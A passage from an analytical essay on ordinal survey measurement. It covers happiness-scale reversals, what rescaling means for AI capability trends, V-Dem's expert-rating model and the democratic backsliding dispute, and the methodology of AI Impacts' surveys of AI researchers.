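One of the nine findings has the same structure. An American experiment called Moving to Opportunity gave randomly chosen families in public housing vouchers to move to areas with less poverty. Of those who moved, 26% later said they were very happy and 17% not too happy, compared with 24% and 29% in the control group. No scores can put the control group ahead. Bond and Lang nevertheless reversed the result with *c* = 1.33, because the estimated spread was larger in the control group. They suggested that a few people had been extremely happy in their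 old neighbourhood and could not replace what they lost. This may be true, but we cannot tell from three answer categories whether such people exist, and Kaiser and Vendrik reasonably call such reversals highly speculative.

Other results can be reversed by changing only the scores assigned to the answers. As American incomes grew between 1973 and 2006, fewer people said they were very happy, but fewer also said they were not too happy. If the three answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, average happiness falls slightly. It stops falling if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik accept that people may use three answers this way, although they found no scores that would produce a statistically significant rise. They think very unequal steps are much less believable on longer scales. On a scale from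 0 to 10, an exponential stretch with *c* = 1 makes the last step about 8,000 times as large as the first.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, turned this intuition into a measure. They take the gaps between neighbouring answers, scaled so that they add up to 1, and compute

$$\text{non-linearity}=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation}}$$

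The measure is 0 when the gaps between answers are equal and 1 when a single gap covers the whole scale. It is 0.36 for the scores that stop American happiness from falling and 0.63 for the exponential stretch of the 0-to-10 scale. In experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that many people use such scales linearly or nearly so, and very few use them in an extreme way. They also got nearly identical results when they asked about life satisfaction on a continuous scale and with discrete answers, which suggests that differences within categories matter little.

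They then recalculated 28,000 coefficients from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the results can change sign if the answers can be given any increasing scores, but only about 25% can if the scores must be plausible given the experiments. Ratios between effects are much less robust than signs. For instance, estimates of how many times worse unemployment is than a loss of income vary substantially even among plausible scales. So happiness surveys can often show which of two groups is better off, but they are a poor guide to how much better off it is.

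### Medians and response times

Comparing medians avoids part of the problem, because the group with the higher median is the same on every increasing scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur credit this point to Chen and co-authors (2022) and Bloem and Oswald (2022). But medians leave out information that matters in studying happiness, since a government may care about the few people who are miserable, and the median can stay the same while their lives get worse.

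In 2023, Liu and Netzer proposed recording how long people take to answer. People decide faster when they are far from the threshold between two answers. Someone who ticks "very happy" at once is probably well above the threshold for that answer, and someone who hesitates is probably close to it. Response times therefore contain information about how people are distributed within a category, and Bond and Lang's reversals depend on that distribution.

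### Does AI capability have a natural scale?

Kaiser and Vendrik's defence works for happiness because few people believe that the last step of a scale is thousands of times larger than the first. In AI, however, stretching a scale exponentially is normal. METR usually plots its time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes the same space, and Epoch AI's ECI is already close to a logarithm of the time horizon.

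The ECI's own formula shows how little the data say about the choice. If *K* = *e*ᶜ replaces the model's capability *C*, and *E* = *e*ᴰ replaces the benchmark's difficulty *D*, the formula becomes

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big)=\frac{K^{\alpha}}{K^{\alpha}+E^{\alpha}}$$

Both sides give identical predicted scores for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could be evidence for *C* over *K*. On the *K* scale, GPT-4's 1.60 and GPT-5's 2.65 become 5.0 and 14.2, and a steady gain of 0.55 units a year becomes growth of 73% a year. METR's curve has the form on the right, where *K* is the time horizon and *E* is the length of the task. The two organisations largely describe the same progress, although one publishes a number that rises in a roughly straight line and the other publishes one that rises exponentially.

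Lewis's claim that capability has no scale with equal steps is therefore correct in an important sense. Hours are a real unit, and "the horizon has doubled" is a statement about task lengths that can be true or false. "Capability has doubled" is a different statement, and taking it literally leads to odd results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and its successor Opus 4.6 at about 12. If capability were proportional to hours, that single update would have added more than all earlier AI research put together. In doublings, it was a step of about 1.3. (The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but earlier pairs of models produce similar comparisons.)

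The ECI's units are still meaningful. One more unit of *C* multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. On a benchmark with slope 2, the factor is 7.4. Anyone who cares about the odds of solving benchmark problems can therefore use the units as they stand. But the ECI cannot establish that multiplying those odds by the same factor always represents the same gain in capability.

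This problem affects claims about acceleration most. Ho and colleagues found that speed jumped in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If we halve all distances above the level that the best models had reached by then, the order of the models stays the same, but the later speed also becomes about 0.35 and the acceleration disappears. A benchmark that only separates newer models from each other fits the new scale just as well if its slope is doubled. We can distinguish the two scales only with benchmarks that separate models on both sides of that level, and only if we assume that their scores really follow the S-curve. There can't be many such benchmarks, since models tend to get close to the top score on a benchmark within a few years.

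### What this means for survey questions

For any increasing relabelling *f* of capability, the speed and the acceleration on the new scale are

$$\frac{df(C)}{dt}=f'(C)\,\dot C,\qquad \frac{d^2f(C)}{dt^2}=f'(C)\,\ddot C+f''(C)\,\dot C^{2}$$

where one dot marks the speed of *C* and two dots its acceleration. Because *f*′ is positive, the speed keeps its sign, so "are models better than a year ago?" has the same answer on every scale. The acceleration gains a second term, which depends on how curved the new scale is and grows with the square of the speed. The faster AI improves, the more the answer to "is progress speeding up?" depends on the scale that the respondent has in mind.

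Researchers who think in hours and researchers who think in doublings can give opposite answers. If the time horizon goes from 2 hours to 8 in one year and to 24 in the next, the gains are 6 and then 16 hours (faster), but 2 and then 1.6 doublings (slower). Survey questions seldom specify the scale, so if 60% of a panel answer "faster", that may only be the share who think in hours. If more researchers get used to METR's logarithmic charts, fewer will answer "faster", even if AI develops exactly as before.

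Some comparisons of speed don't depend on the scale. If one laboratory's best model improved from 110 to 140 while another's improved from 115 to 130, the first laboratory made more progress under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order, because its range contains the other's. Such a rescaling also can't change whether one laboratory has overtaken another.

Using the median is the most useful reply to Bond and Lang for AI surveys, and it has fewer drawbacks there than in happiness research. Each person has their own happiness, but a panel of researchers judges more or less the same models, so the middle judgement is a natural summary that a few extreme opinions don't distort. The median only gives an order, so it can show that researchers rate this year's models above last year's, but not that the improvement was larger than the previous one. It also helps less when answers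 pile up in one category. If 60% answer "much better" one year and 80% the next, the median answer is "much better" both times, and an analyst must again assume a distribution to rank the two years.

Response times could help with that problem, and web surveys can record them easily. If the 80% also answer faster than the 60% did, their views have probably moved further beyond the threshold. In a panel of 25 busy experts, though, one phone call in the middle of the questionnaire could distort the response times by more than the effect that Liu and Netzer describe.

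Neither reply settles whether respondents think in hours or in doublings. The question has to specify the scale, for example by asking whether the length of the longest task AI can complete reliably now doubles in less time, the same time or more time than before. People may still space their answers unevenly along that scale, but Kaiser and Lepinteur found only mild non-linearity, which is encouraging. Their finding comes mostly from questions about people's own lives, however, so somebody would have to repeat the experiments with AI researchers.

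## Expert ratings of democracy and the problem of shifting standards

Experts who rate many cases reveal much more about how they use a rating scale than a household that answers "up" or "the same" once in a price survey, because the pattern of their ratings shows who is strict and who is careless. The largest project to use this is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg. It turns ordered ratings from over 4,200 country experts into yearly series that mostly start in 1900, and for some countries in 1789. According to *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, V-Dem has replaced the older Polity ratings as the most frequently used source of democracy ratings.

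V-Dem's experts mostly answer questions about specific aspects of democracy. For example, they rate how free a country's citizens were from political killings in a given year, from 0 (the killings are systematic, and top leaders typically approve of them) through 2 (they happen occasionally) to 4 (there are none). Around five experts independently rate each country and year. They can't look the answer up, since many governments hide such killings. They may also use the scale differently, so that one expert's "somewhat respected" is another's "mostly respected".

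### From ratings to a yearly series

Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how V-Dem combines the ratings. They assume that country *c* has a true value *z* in year *t*, and that expert *r* perceives it with an error *e*:

$$\tilde y_{ctr}=z_{ct}+e_{ctr}$$

The errors average zero, and their typical size σ differs from expert to expert. Each expert also has their own thresholds τ, and gives the *k*-th answer if the perceived value lies between thresholds *k* − 1 and *k*. With normally distributed errors, the probability of that answer is

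$$\Pr(y_{ctr}=k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k}-z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k-1}-z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

This is an ordered probit like Carlson and Parkin's, except that they gave all respondents the same thresholds. Here are the thresholds of two invented experts:

| Rating | Carla perceives | David perceives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below −1.5 | below −0.5 |
| 1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
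| 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 4 | above 1.5 | above 2.5 |

If Carla rates a country 3 and David rates it 2, they agree, since both ratings imply a value between 0.5 and 1.5. If both rate it 3, they disagree, because David's 3 implies a higher value than Carla's.

An expert's reliability also affects her answers. Suppose the country's true value is 1.0. If Carla's typical error is 0.5, she has a 68% chance of answering 3. If it is 1.5, that chance drops to 26%, and she is more likely to answer 4 (37%). The model therefore gives more weight to experts whose typical error is smaller.

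The model estimates how strict and how careful each expert is from the cases that several experts have rated. If David's ratings rise and fall with Carla's but are nearly always one category lower, the model infers that he has higher thresholds. If his ratings are unrelated to the other experts' ratings, it infers that he makes large errors. This procedure is weak because it measures reliability by agreement. An expert who has noticed something that four colleagues missed will look unreliable, while five experts will look highly reliable if they all rely on the same newspaper.

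Some experts have rated too few cases for their four thresholds and typical error to be estimated well. Pemstein and colleagues deal with this by **partial pooling**, pulling each expert's thresholds towards the average for experts on the same country, and each country's average towards the world average. They allow a spread of 0.2 at both steps, on a scale where countries differ by about 1, so Carla and David, a full unit apart, would be an unusual pair. Suppose David's own ratings put a threshold 0.6 above his country's average. If he has rated few cases and the standard error is 0.4, the pooled estimate is only 0.12 above the average. If he has rated more and the standard error is 0.1, it is 0.48 above. They call the value 0.2 somewhat arbitrary, though they chose it after much experimentation.

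The model also needs a starting value for each country. The usual choice is to treat every country as average until the ratings show otherwise, but this gave odd results. The estimate for the Netherlands fell in 2013–2014, the only period when every expert agreed it had no political killings. Pemstein and colleagues now start from the experts' average rating, weighted by how confident each expert felt, and let the model correct it. V-Dem's estimate therefore stays close to a simple average where the data contain little evidence about thresholds.

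To express uncertainty, V-Dem uses a computer to draw 1,800 sets of values for all these quantities, each reasonably consistent with the ratings. It publishes the median and a band that contains 68% of the draws. The band is narrower when more experts rate a case and when those experts are more reliable. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, if two bands don't overlap, measurement error does not explain the difference. This rule is lenient for 68% bands. If two independent estimates have equally wide bands that just touch, chance alone would produce a difference between the estimates at least that large about 16% of the time.

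V-Dem's uncertainty bands would be far too narrow if it counted every year separately. Five experts who give a northern European country a 4 for sixty years seem to agree sixty times, but each may have made only one judgement, because V-Dem's website lets them drag a rating across decades. Pemstein and colleagues therefore count any period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. A monthly AI survey would need a similar rule for respondents who just repeat last month's answer.

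They also tried to smooth the series by tying each year's estimate to the previous year's. They dropped the smoothing because Germany's high post-war scores raised the estimates for the years of the Holocaust, which every expert had put in the lowest category. Researchers who want to detect a sudden jump in AI capability have the same reason to be careful with smoothing.

### Linking experts who rate different countries

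Experts on the same country typically rate the same hundred or so years, so the model can easily compare those experts with each other. Comparing experts on different countries is much harder, since most of them rate only one. Suppose Carla rates only country X, David rates only country Y, and both answer 3. The table shows that Y is doing better, but nobody could tell that from their two ratings alone.

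V-Dem asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, which shows how strict they are compared with the experts there. Other experts rate several additional countries for one year, usually 2012. They sometimes see a country quite differently from experts who follow it closely, and their ratings caused visible jumps in the series. V-Dem now uses these one-year ratings only to estimate experts' thresholds.

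Few experts know several countries well enough to rate them all, so since 2016 V-Dem has also used **anchoring vignettes**, short fixed descriptions of imaginary cases that everybody rates. The political scientist Gary King and co-authors proposed the technique in 2004. A vignette for the question about political killings might read: "Police officers killed two opposition organisers last year. The government condemned the killings, and a court convicted the officers." If Carla rates this 3 and David rates it 2, the difference must come from their thresholds or from chance, because both have the same information about the case. Adding a few more vignettes reduces the role of chance.

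V-Dem writes each vignette to fall close to a threshold, and spreads the vignettes across the whole scale. An expert on Sweden may never have had a reason to answer 0 or 1, so only the vignette ratings can show where that expert's lower thresholds are. Typically, close to 80% of returning experts have agreed to rate the vignettes. Good vignettes are hard to write, however. If experts disagree a lot about which of two vignettes describes the freer country, their ratings reveal little about thresholds. V-Dem replaced the worst fifth of its vignettes in 2018. The method also assumes that people judge an imaginary country by the same standards as a real one. Pemstein and colleagues concede that an expert may even apply different thresholds to two real countries.

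### When every expert changes at once

**Shifting standards** are changes over time in what respondents require before they give a certain answer. If only David becomes stricter, his colleagues' ratings of the same country will expose him. But suppose all experts raise all their thresholds by δ. The probability of each answer depends only on the distance between threshold and true value, and

$$(\tau_{r,k}+\delta)-z_{ct}=\tau_{r,k}-(z_{ct}-\delta)$$

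so the ratings look exactly as they would if every country had become worse by δ.

Suppose a country stays at 1.0 while both experts raise their thresholds by 0.6. Carla now requires 1.1 for a 3, so she answers 2. David requires 1.1 for a 2, so he answers 1. Both ratings fall by one category although the country has not changed. Because the model holds each expert's thresholds fixed across years, it estimates that the country has declined. The uncertainty band does not reveal the error, because the experts agree as much as before.

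V-Dem has found that experts who rate different periods apply different standards. Its historical experts, who rate the nineteenth century and continue to 1920, tend to give higher scores than the experts who start in 1900, probably because most of the countries they rate were less free. V-Dem could measure and correct this difference because both groups rated the years from 1900 to 1920. This comparison is not possible when all experts' standards change together, because no group still uses the old ones.

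V-Dem's model cannot correct for a change in standards that all experts share. Its vignettes, which describe imaginary countries, and its experts who rate several countries only help it compare experts with each other. Vignettes could do more if the same people rated the same ones every year and the analysts let thresholds move over time. A panel that had become stricter would then give lower ratings to descriptions that had not changed. However, this would not reveal a shared misperception of real countries. If newspapers start to report abuses that they used to ignore, experts may believe that abuses have increased, while their ratings of imaginary countries stay the same.

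### Did democracy decline, or did the experts become stricter?

According to V-Dem's 2023 annual report, the level of democracy the average person lived under had fallen back to its 1986 level by 2022. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked for this decline in facts that take little judgement to establish, and mostly didn't find it.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Governing party loses elections | more often between 1980 and 2000, no clear trend since |
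| Winners' share of votes and seats | mostly falling since 1980 |
| Multiparty competition (index from 0 to 1) | from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Executive controls all lawmaking chambers | over 70% of countries before 1990, about 55% around 2010 |
| Leaders try to evade term limits | 60 of 234 cases in 2000–2018 (34 successful), no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | rising since about 2000 |
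| Journalists murdered | falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng combined twelve indicators, without the two on journalists, into one index. In 2020 the index was almost as high as it had ever been, while V-Dem's scores had fallen modestly since 2000. When they weighted countries by population, their index also fell from about 2018, but this decline depended heavily on India and China.

Little and Meng suggested that the experts had grown more pessimistic. In their model, something that affects all experts at once, such as more reporting on attacks on democracy, adds directly to the measured change. Among countries with at least one reported event of democratic erosion, the average number of reported events more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Little and Meng also considered that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that their indicators miss, but they would then expect these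 leaders to win elections more often, which has not happened. They claim only that the evidence for a large global decline is too weak, not that democracy has held steady.

V-Dem researchers Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied the same year in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They conceded that their model probably could not adjust if all experts on a country became stricter at the same time, but they looked for signs of this and found almost none.

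V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings whenever they add a new year. If they had come to see those ratings as too generous, many should have lowered them. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions for the 23 expert-rated indicators behind V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any scores, and those who had did not consistently lower them. This is weak evidence that standards stayed the same, because busy experts have little reason to reopen old ratings even if they have become stricter.

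They also argued that a shared bias should lower scores about equally in every country, whereas between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 clearly improved, and more than 100 showed no clear change. But a shared shift in thresholds can lower some countries' scores and leave others unchanged. When Carla and David raise their thresholds by 0.6, the country at 1.0 drops a category and a country at 1.3 does not. The differences between questions are better evidence against a shared bias. Ratings of censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society fell most often, while ratings of how elections are run declined least. General pessimism among the raters would be unlikely to affect the questions so differently. Little and Meng's own count of jailed journalists also suggests a decline.

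Knutsen and colleagues also had good objections to the twelve-part index. Many of its indicators reach their highest value in countries that are far from fully democratic, so these countries can become much less democratic before their scores fall. The scale for competition in legislative elections has seven steps, and the opposition wins no seats in any of the lowest five. In 43% of cases, at least a quarter of the indicators are missing. Among countries that score 0.4 or higher on V-Dem's 0-to-1 index, the correlation between the two indices is only 0.16.

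*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that V-Dem's researchers ran in 2024 on 334 of their own experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half the experts answered this question first, so that they would have the global decline in mind when they judged the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated their own country at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 among the others, a difference that chance could explain. Question order did affect answers to a control question about restaurants in the expert's country, on which the first group was more pessimistic (0.63 compared with 0.71).

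Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate global trends from what they know about their own country. I would not put it so strongly, because the 95% confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants.

 A single survey question is also a mild stimulus compared with years of headlines that every expert has already read.

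The same researchers compared the experts' opinions with their ratings. They predicted how ratings of liberal democracy would have changed since 2012 if the panel were as pessimistic as the real one, and if it were optimistic to the same degree. On a scale from −1 to 1, the predicted change was −0.03 for the pessimistic panel and 0.04 for the optimistic one. Marquardt and colleagues consider this a small difference, and on the full scale it is. But the average change in the real ratings was also only −0.03, so even a small bias could account for much of the global trend. The comparison doesn't show that it did, since experts may be pessimistic about the world because they have watched their own country decline.

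Other researchers have reached conclusions between those of the two camps. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) used observable facts to predict the scores of three democracy indices. They found that democracy had declined, but later and less than some of the original indices suggest. Two of these researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply. For the United States, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports little evidence that experts who regularly take part in the Bright Line Watch surveys are more alarmist than those who rarely do, but this comparison could not reveal a bias that both groups share. Most of these findings would fit a small real decline that the ratings somewhat exaggerate, but nobody has measured the exaggeration.

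### What an AI panel would need

Shared drift would be a bigger problem for an AI survey than it is for V-Dem. If experts become stricter about all countries, V-Dem can still show fairly well which countries are freer than others. A survey that asks only about the best current AI system has only one case per date, so drift could distort the entire series. Standards are also likely to shift quickly, because researchers get used to each new model within months.

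Estimating personal thresholds would require repeated ratings from the same people. Someone who rates one model every three months provides only four ratings a year, very few for estimating that person's four thresholds and typical error. Partial pooling would then largely replace the person's thresholds with the group's. Having everyone rate about ten models, old and new, in each round would be better. New members could begin with older models. V-Dem now asks its recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well as recent years. Their scores have been closer to those of long-serving experts than earlier recruits' scores were.

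The panel would also need staff from different laboratories to rate some of the same models. Anthropic's staff can rate unreleased Claude models and OpenAI's staff can rate their own, much as most V-Dem experts rate only one country. If both groups also rate the same public models, analysts can work out which group rates more strictly and adjust the ratings of the unreleased models accordingly.

Finally, some items would have to stay fixed, and here AI researchers have an advantage over political scientists. Experts cannot observe the Germany of 1950 again, but they can run an old model unchanged if someone has kept a copy. If the same people rate it 3 one year and 2 the next, their standards have changed. Models with openly available weights suit this purpose best, because a company can withdraw the others. Respondents should use the old model again before they rate it, since they may remember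 it as worse than it was.

Old AI models can't show where the upper thresholds lie, so the panel would need vignettes about abilities that no system has yet. One might read: "An AI system receives a question that would take an experienced researcher a month. It returns a paper that the researcher would publish without changes." The analysts would then have to let thresholds move between rounds, which V-Dem's statistical model does not do, and estimate the movement from ratings of the old AI models and the vignettes.

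Even this would not reveal a shared misjudgement of a new model, for example in the enthusiasm just after its release. Detecting one requires outside measurements such as the ECI, which can also be wrong. If the panel saw progress slow down while the ECI kept rising at the same rate, the ratings of the old models would show whether the panel had become stricter. If it had not become stricter, researchers would still have to find out whether the panel had misjudged the new models or the benchmarks had failed to measure something. The dispute about democracy is over roughly the same question.

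## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

The large surveys of AI researchers repeat nearly identical questions over the years, but they have no fixed items of this kind, such as old models that everyone rates again. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar 2019 survey that also went to everyone who had answered in 2016. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. An article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem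 csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures.

| Survey | Invited | Response rate | Answers analysed | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,652 | 20% | 296 | 2060 |
| 2022 | authors at two conferences | about 17% | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

The last column shows the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts defines this as when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents a definition that is easier to meet, under which machines only had to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

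Most questions in these surveys ask for a probability or a year, though some have ordered answers. For a date, each respondent gives three points, for example the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. The averaging method affects the result slightly. When Zhang and colleagues used medians of the curves' parameters instead, the 2016 answers gave 2058.

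### Who answers

At most, about one in five of the invited researchers replied. Non-response, whether to single questions or to the whole survey, distorts results if the people who don't answer would have answered differently. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, few people skip single questions. In 2023, on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

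People who never started the survey are harder to study. In 2023, women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of it. In 2016, nonrespondents had spent an average of 11.1 years in the field, compared with 8.6 for respondents. In 2024, AI Impacts included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take the survey, and twelve people used it.

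If the same kinds of people decline every survey, they may distort the level of a series without distorting its changes much. A change in who responds is a bigger problem because it can look like a change in opinion. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A panel with equal numbers from each group would average 52 years. If the share who had studied in Asia rose to 70%, the average would drop to 43, even if nobody changed their mind. In 2023 AI Impacts drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect on opinions.

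The surveys probably also miss many of the people best placed to judge current systems. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample, because these companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts collects addresses. Most respondents therefore get to know the newest models only after their public release, if at all.

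### The first or second half of a career

In 2016 AI Impacts asked whether the rate of progress in machine learning had been faster in the first or the second half of the respondent's career. Grace and colleagues write that 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. A table in their appendix has slightly different shares, and they don't explain the difference. Carlson and Parkin's formulas, with *d* as the smallest difference in speed that a respondent would mention, give these results:

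| Source of the shares | Second half | About equal | First half | Mean *m* | Spread *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 67% | 23% (remainder) | 10% | 2.05*d* | 2.38*d* |
| Appendix | 65% | 24% | 11% | 1.92*d* | 2.38*d* |

The difference between the two means is unimportant. Even if all 352 respondents saw the question, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.4*d*.

A mean of 2.05*d* means that, for the average respondent, progress had sped up by about twice the smallest difference they would mention. It does not measure how fast progress was, because the difference between halves is the same for a field that went from 1 unit a year to 2 as for a field that went from 10 to 11. Estimating *d* would require a separate data series on the speed of machine learning progress, and the survey was meant to provide that information.

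Respondents with careers of different lengths also compared different periods. The median career was 6 years, so a typical respondent compared roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016, while someone with twenty years of experience compared 1996–2006 with 2006–2016. Both may have been right, but the average of their answers doesn't describe any particular period. Analysts could sort the answers by career length to see roughly when progress sped up, since people with four years in the field compared 2012–2014 with 2014–2016 and people with eight compared 2008–2012 with 2012–2016. With a few hundred answers, though, the groups would be rather small.

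The question may also be biased towards the answer "second half". AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, so the survey missed anyone who had left because their area had stalled. Students in the first years of their careers also probably miss some of the progress around them.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023, this time about the area of AI in which the respondent had worked longest. Most people again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, which had a median of 5 years. The two results together don't show that progress has sped up twice. A typical respondent in 2016 compared two halves of a period that ended that year, and a typical respondent in 2023 compared two halves of a period that began around 2018. Neither compared 2013–2016 with the years after 2018, so progress could have slowed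 down in between without anyone reporting it.

### The fraction of the way to human level

Robin Hanson's question about how much of the distance to human level a subfield had covered in twenty years does produce a speed. If the field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years and continues at the same pace, it will need another

$$T\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

years. Someone who answers 5% for the last twenty years implies another 380 years, and someone who answers 10% implies 180. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did this calculation for Hanson's respondents and got a median of 372 years from 2020, which would put human-level AI in 2392.

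Hanson also asked whether progress was getting faster. Four people said it was, three said it was staying the same, and two said it was slowing down. He recorded no answer for the other six. The conversion formula gives a mean of 0.69*d* for the nine answers, with a margin of error of about ±1.7*d*, which is too wide to show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

Machine-learning researchers also answered a version of this question in the 2016 survey. They gave their subfield and how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the remaining path to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts received 111 responses, far more than Hanson had.

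The weak point is the word "fraction", because it only makes sense if the whole distance can be measured on a scale. Suppose human level means being able to do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the time horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 over two years.

| Respondent thinks in | Covered in two years | Fraction of the way | Time left at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 14 of 1,998 hours | 0.7% | 283 years |
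| Doublings | 3 of about 10 doublings | 30% | 4.6 years |

The question does not tell respondents which calculation to make, so Hanson's 372 years may reflect the scale they had in mind more than it reflects AI progress. The fraction also depends on how far away they place human level. A researcher who comes to think the full distance is twice as long will halve her answer, even if her view of the last twenty years' progress hasn't changed.

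### Reading progress from forecast dates

If researchers expect human-level AI sooner than they did last year, it seems natural to conclude that there has been a lot of progress. But the date combines several judgements. Write *R* for the distance that a respondent thinks remains in year *t*, and *v* for the speed they expect from then on. The arrival date is

$$A_t=t+\frac{R_t}{v_t}$$

When progress matches expectations, *R* shrinks by *v* each year and *A* stays the same. An unchanged date therefore means that progress was as fast as expected, whatever that speed was. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved only from 2061 to 2060. METR later found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months during the second half of that period.

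The largest shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, when the date moved from 2060 to 2047. In 2022 it had been about 37 years away. The table shows some ways to get the new date. Its unit is the amount of progress that respondents in 2022 expected in one year.

| | Covered in 14 months | Distance left | Expected speed | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 1.2 | 35.8 | 1 | 35.8 |
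| Sudden leap | 14.2 | 22.8 | 1 | 22.8 |
| Faster pace from now on | 1.2 | 35.8 | 1.57 | 22.8 |
| Less left to do than thought | 1.2 | 22.8 | 1 | 22.8 |

The second row is the only one in which AI progressed unusually fast during those fourteen months, about twelve times as fast as expected. In the last row, nothing unusual happened, but researchers decided that less progress was still needed than they had thought, for example because they now believed larger versions of existing models would be enough.

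The answers about specific tasks help distinguish between these explanations. The two surveys shared 32 questions about when AI would be able to do things like folding laundry or writing a hit song. After a sudden leap of 14.2 units, a task previously ten years away would already be feasible. With a 57% faster pace, that task would come 3.2 years earlier than expected, and one five years away would come 1.4 years earlier. In fact, the dates moved 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This rules out the leap, but would fit a modest increase in expected speed together with a changed view of what remains after these tasks. Respondents may also expect the faster pace to come later, for instance once AI does much of the research.

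Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, which also suggests that the thirteen-year revision doesn't measure speed, because it falls entirely into the slower period before then. Between October 2023 and December 2024, mostly after the break, the date moved by only five years. If revisions followed the speed of progress, the larger one should have come after the break. This isn't proof, because researchers may react late and the break itself depends on the scale. But in the year before the 2023 survey, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. Many researchers probably revised their views then because they had just tried the systems or heard others discuss them.

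Zhang and colleagues calculated that, between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while the equivalent date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2058 to 2060. Only 27 people had answered the bestseller question in 2016. Since the 2019 definition of human level was easier to meet, respondents would probably have given an even later date under the old one. They seem to have thought that AI would soon write well but would still be far from human level.

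Zhang and colleagues also tracked individuals, which none of the other surveys did. Of the 352 people who had answered in 2016, 84 replied again, and 49 of them could be matched to their earlier answers on the same question. Their forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Changes in the sample can't explain this shift, because the same people answered both times. But with only 49 people, the shift isn't statistically significant, and the group is probably unusual, since researchers who had studied in Asia were much less likely to reply a second time.

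### The same question in other words

When AI Impacts asks for dates, it gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and has them fill in the years, and gives the other half fixed years and has them fill in the probabilities. A consistent person would describe the same curve either way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent with fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. The median respondent with fixed years gave a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After curve fitting, the two versions put the 50% point at 17 and 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities made the expected time 57% shorter.

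A change of wording moved the forecast date by 17 years, more than the date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts weights both versions of the question equally in every survey, so the mix of wordings stays constant. The shift between 2022 and 2023 was real, since even the later of the two dates from 2023 was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

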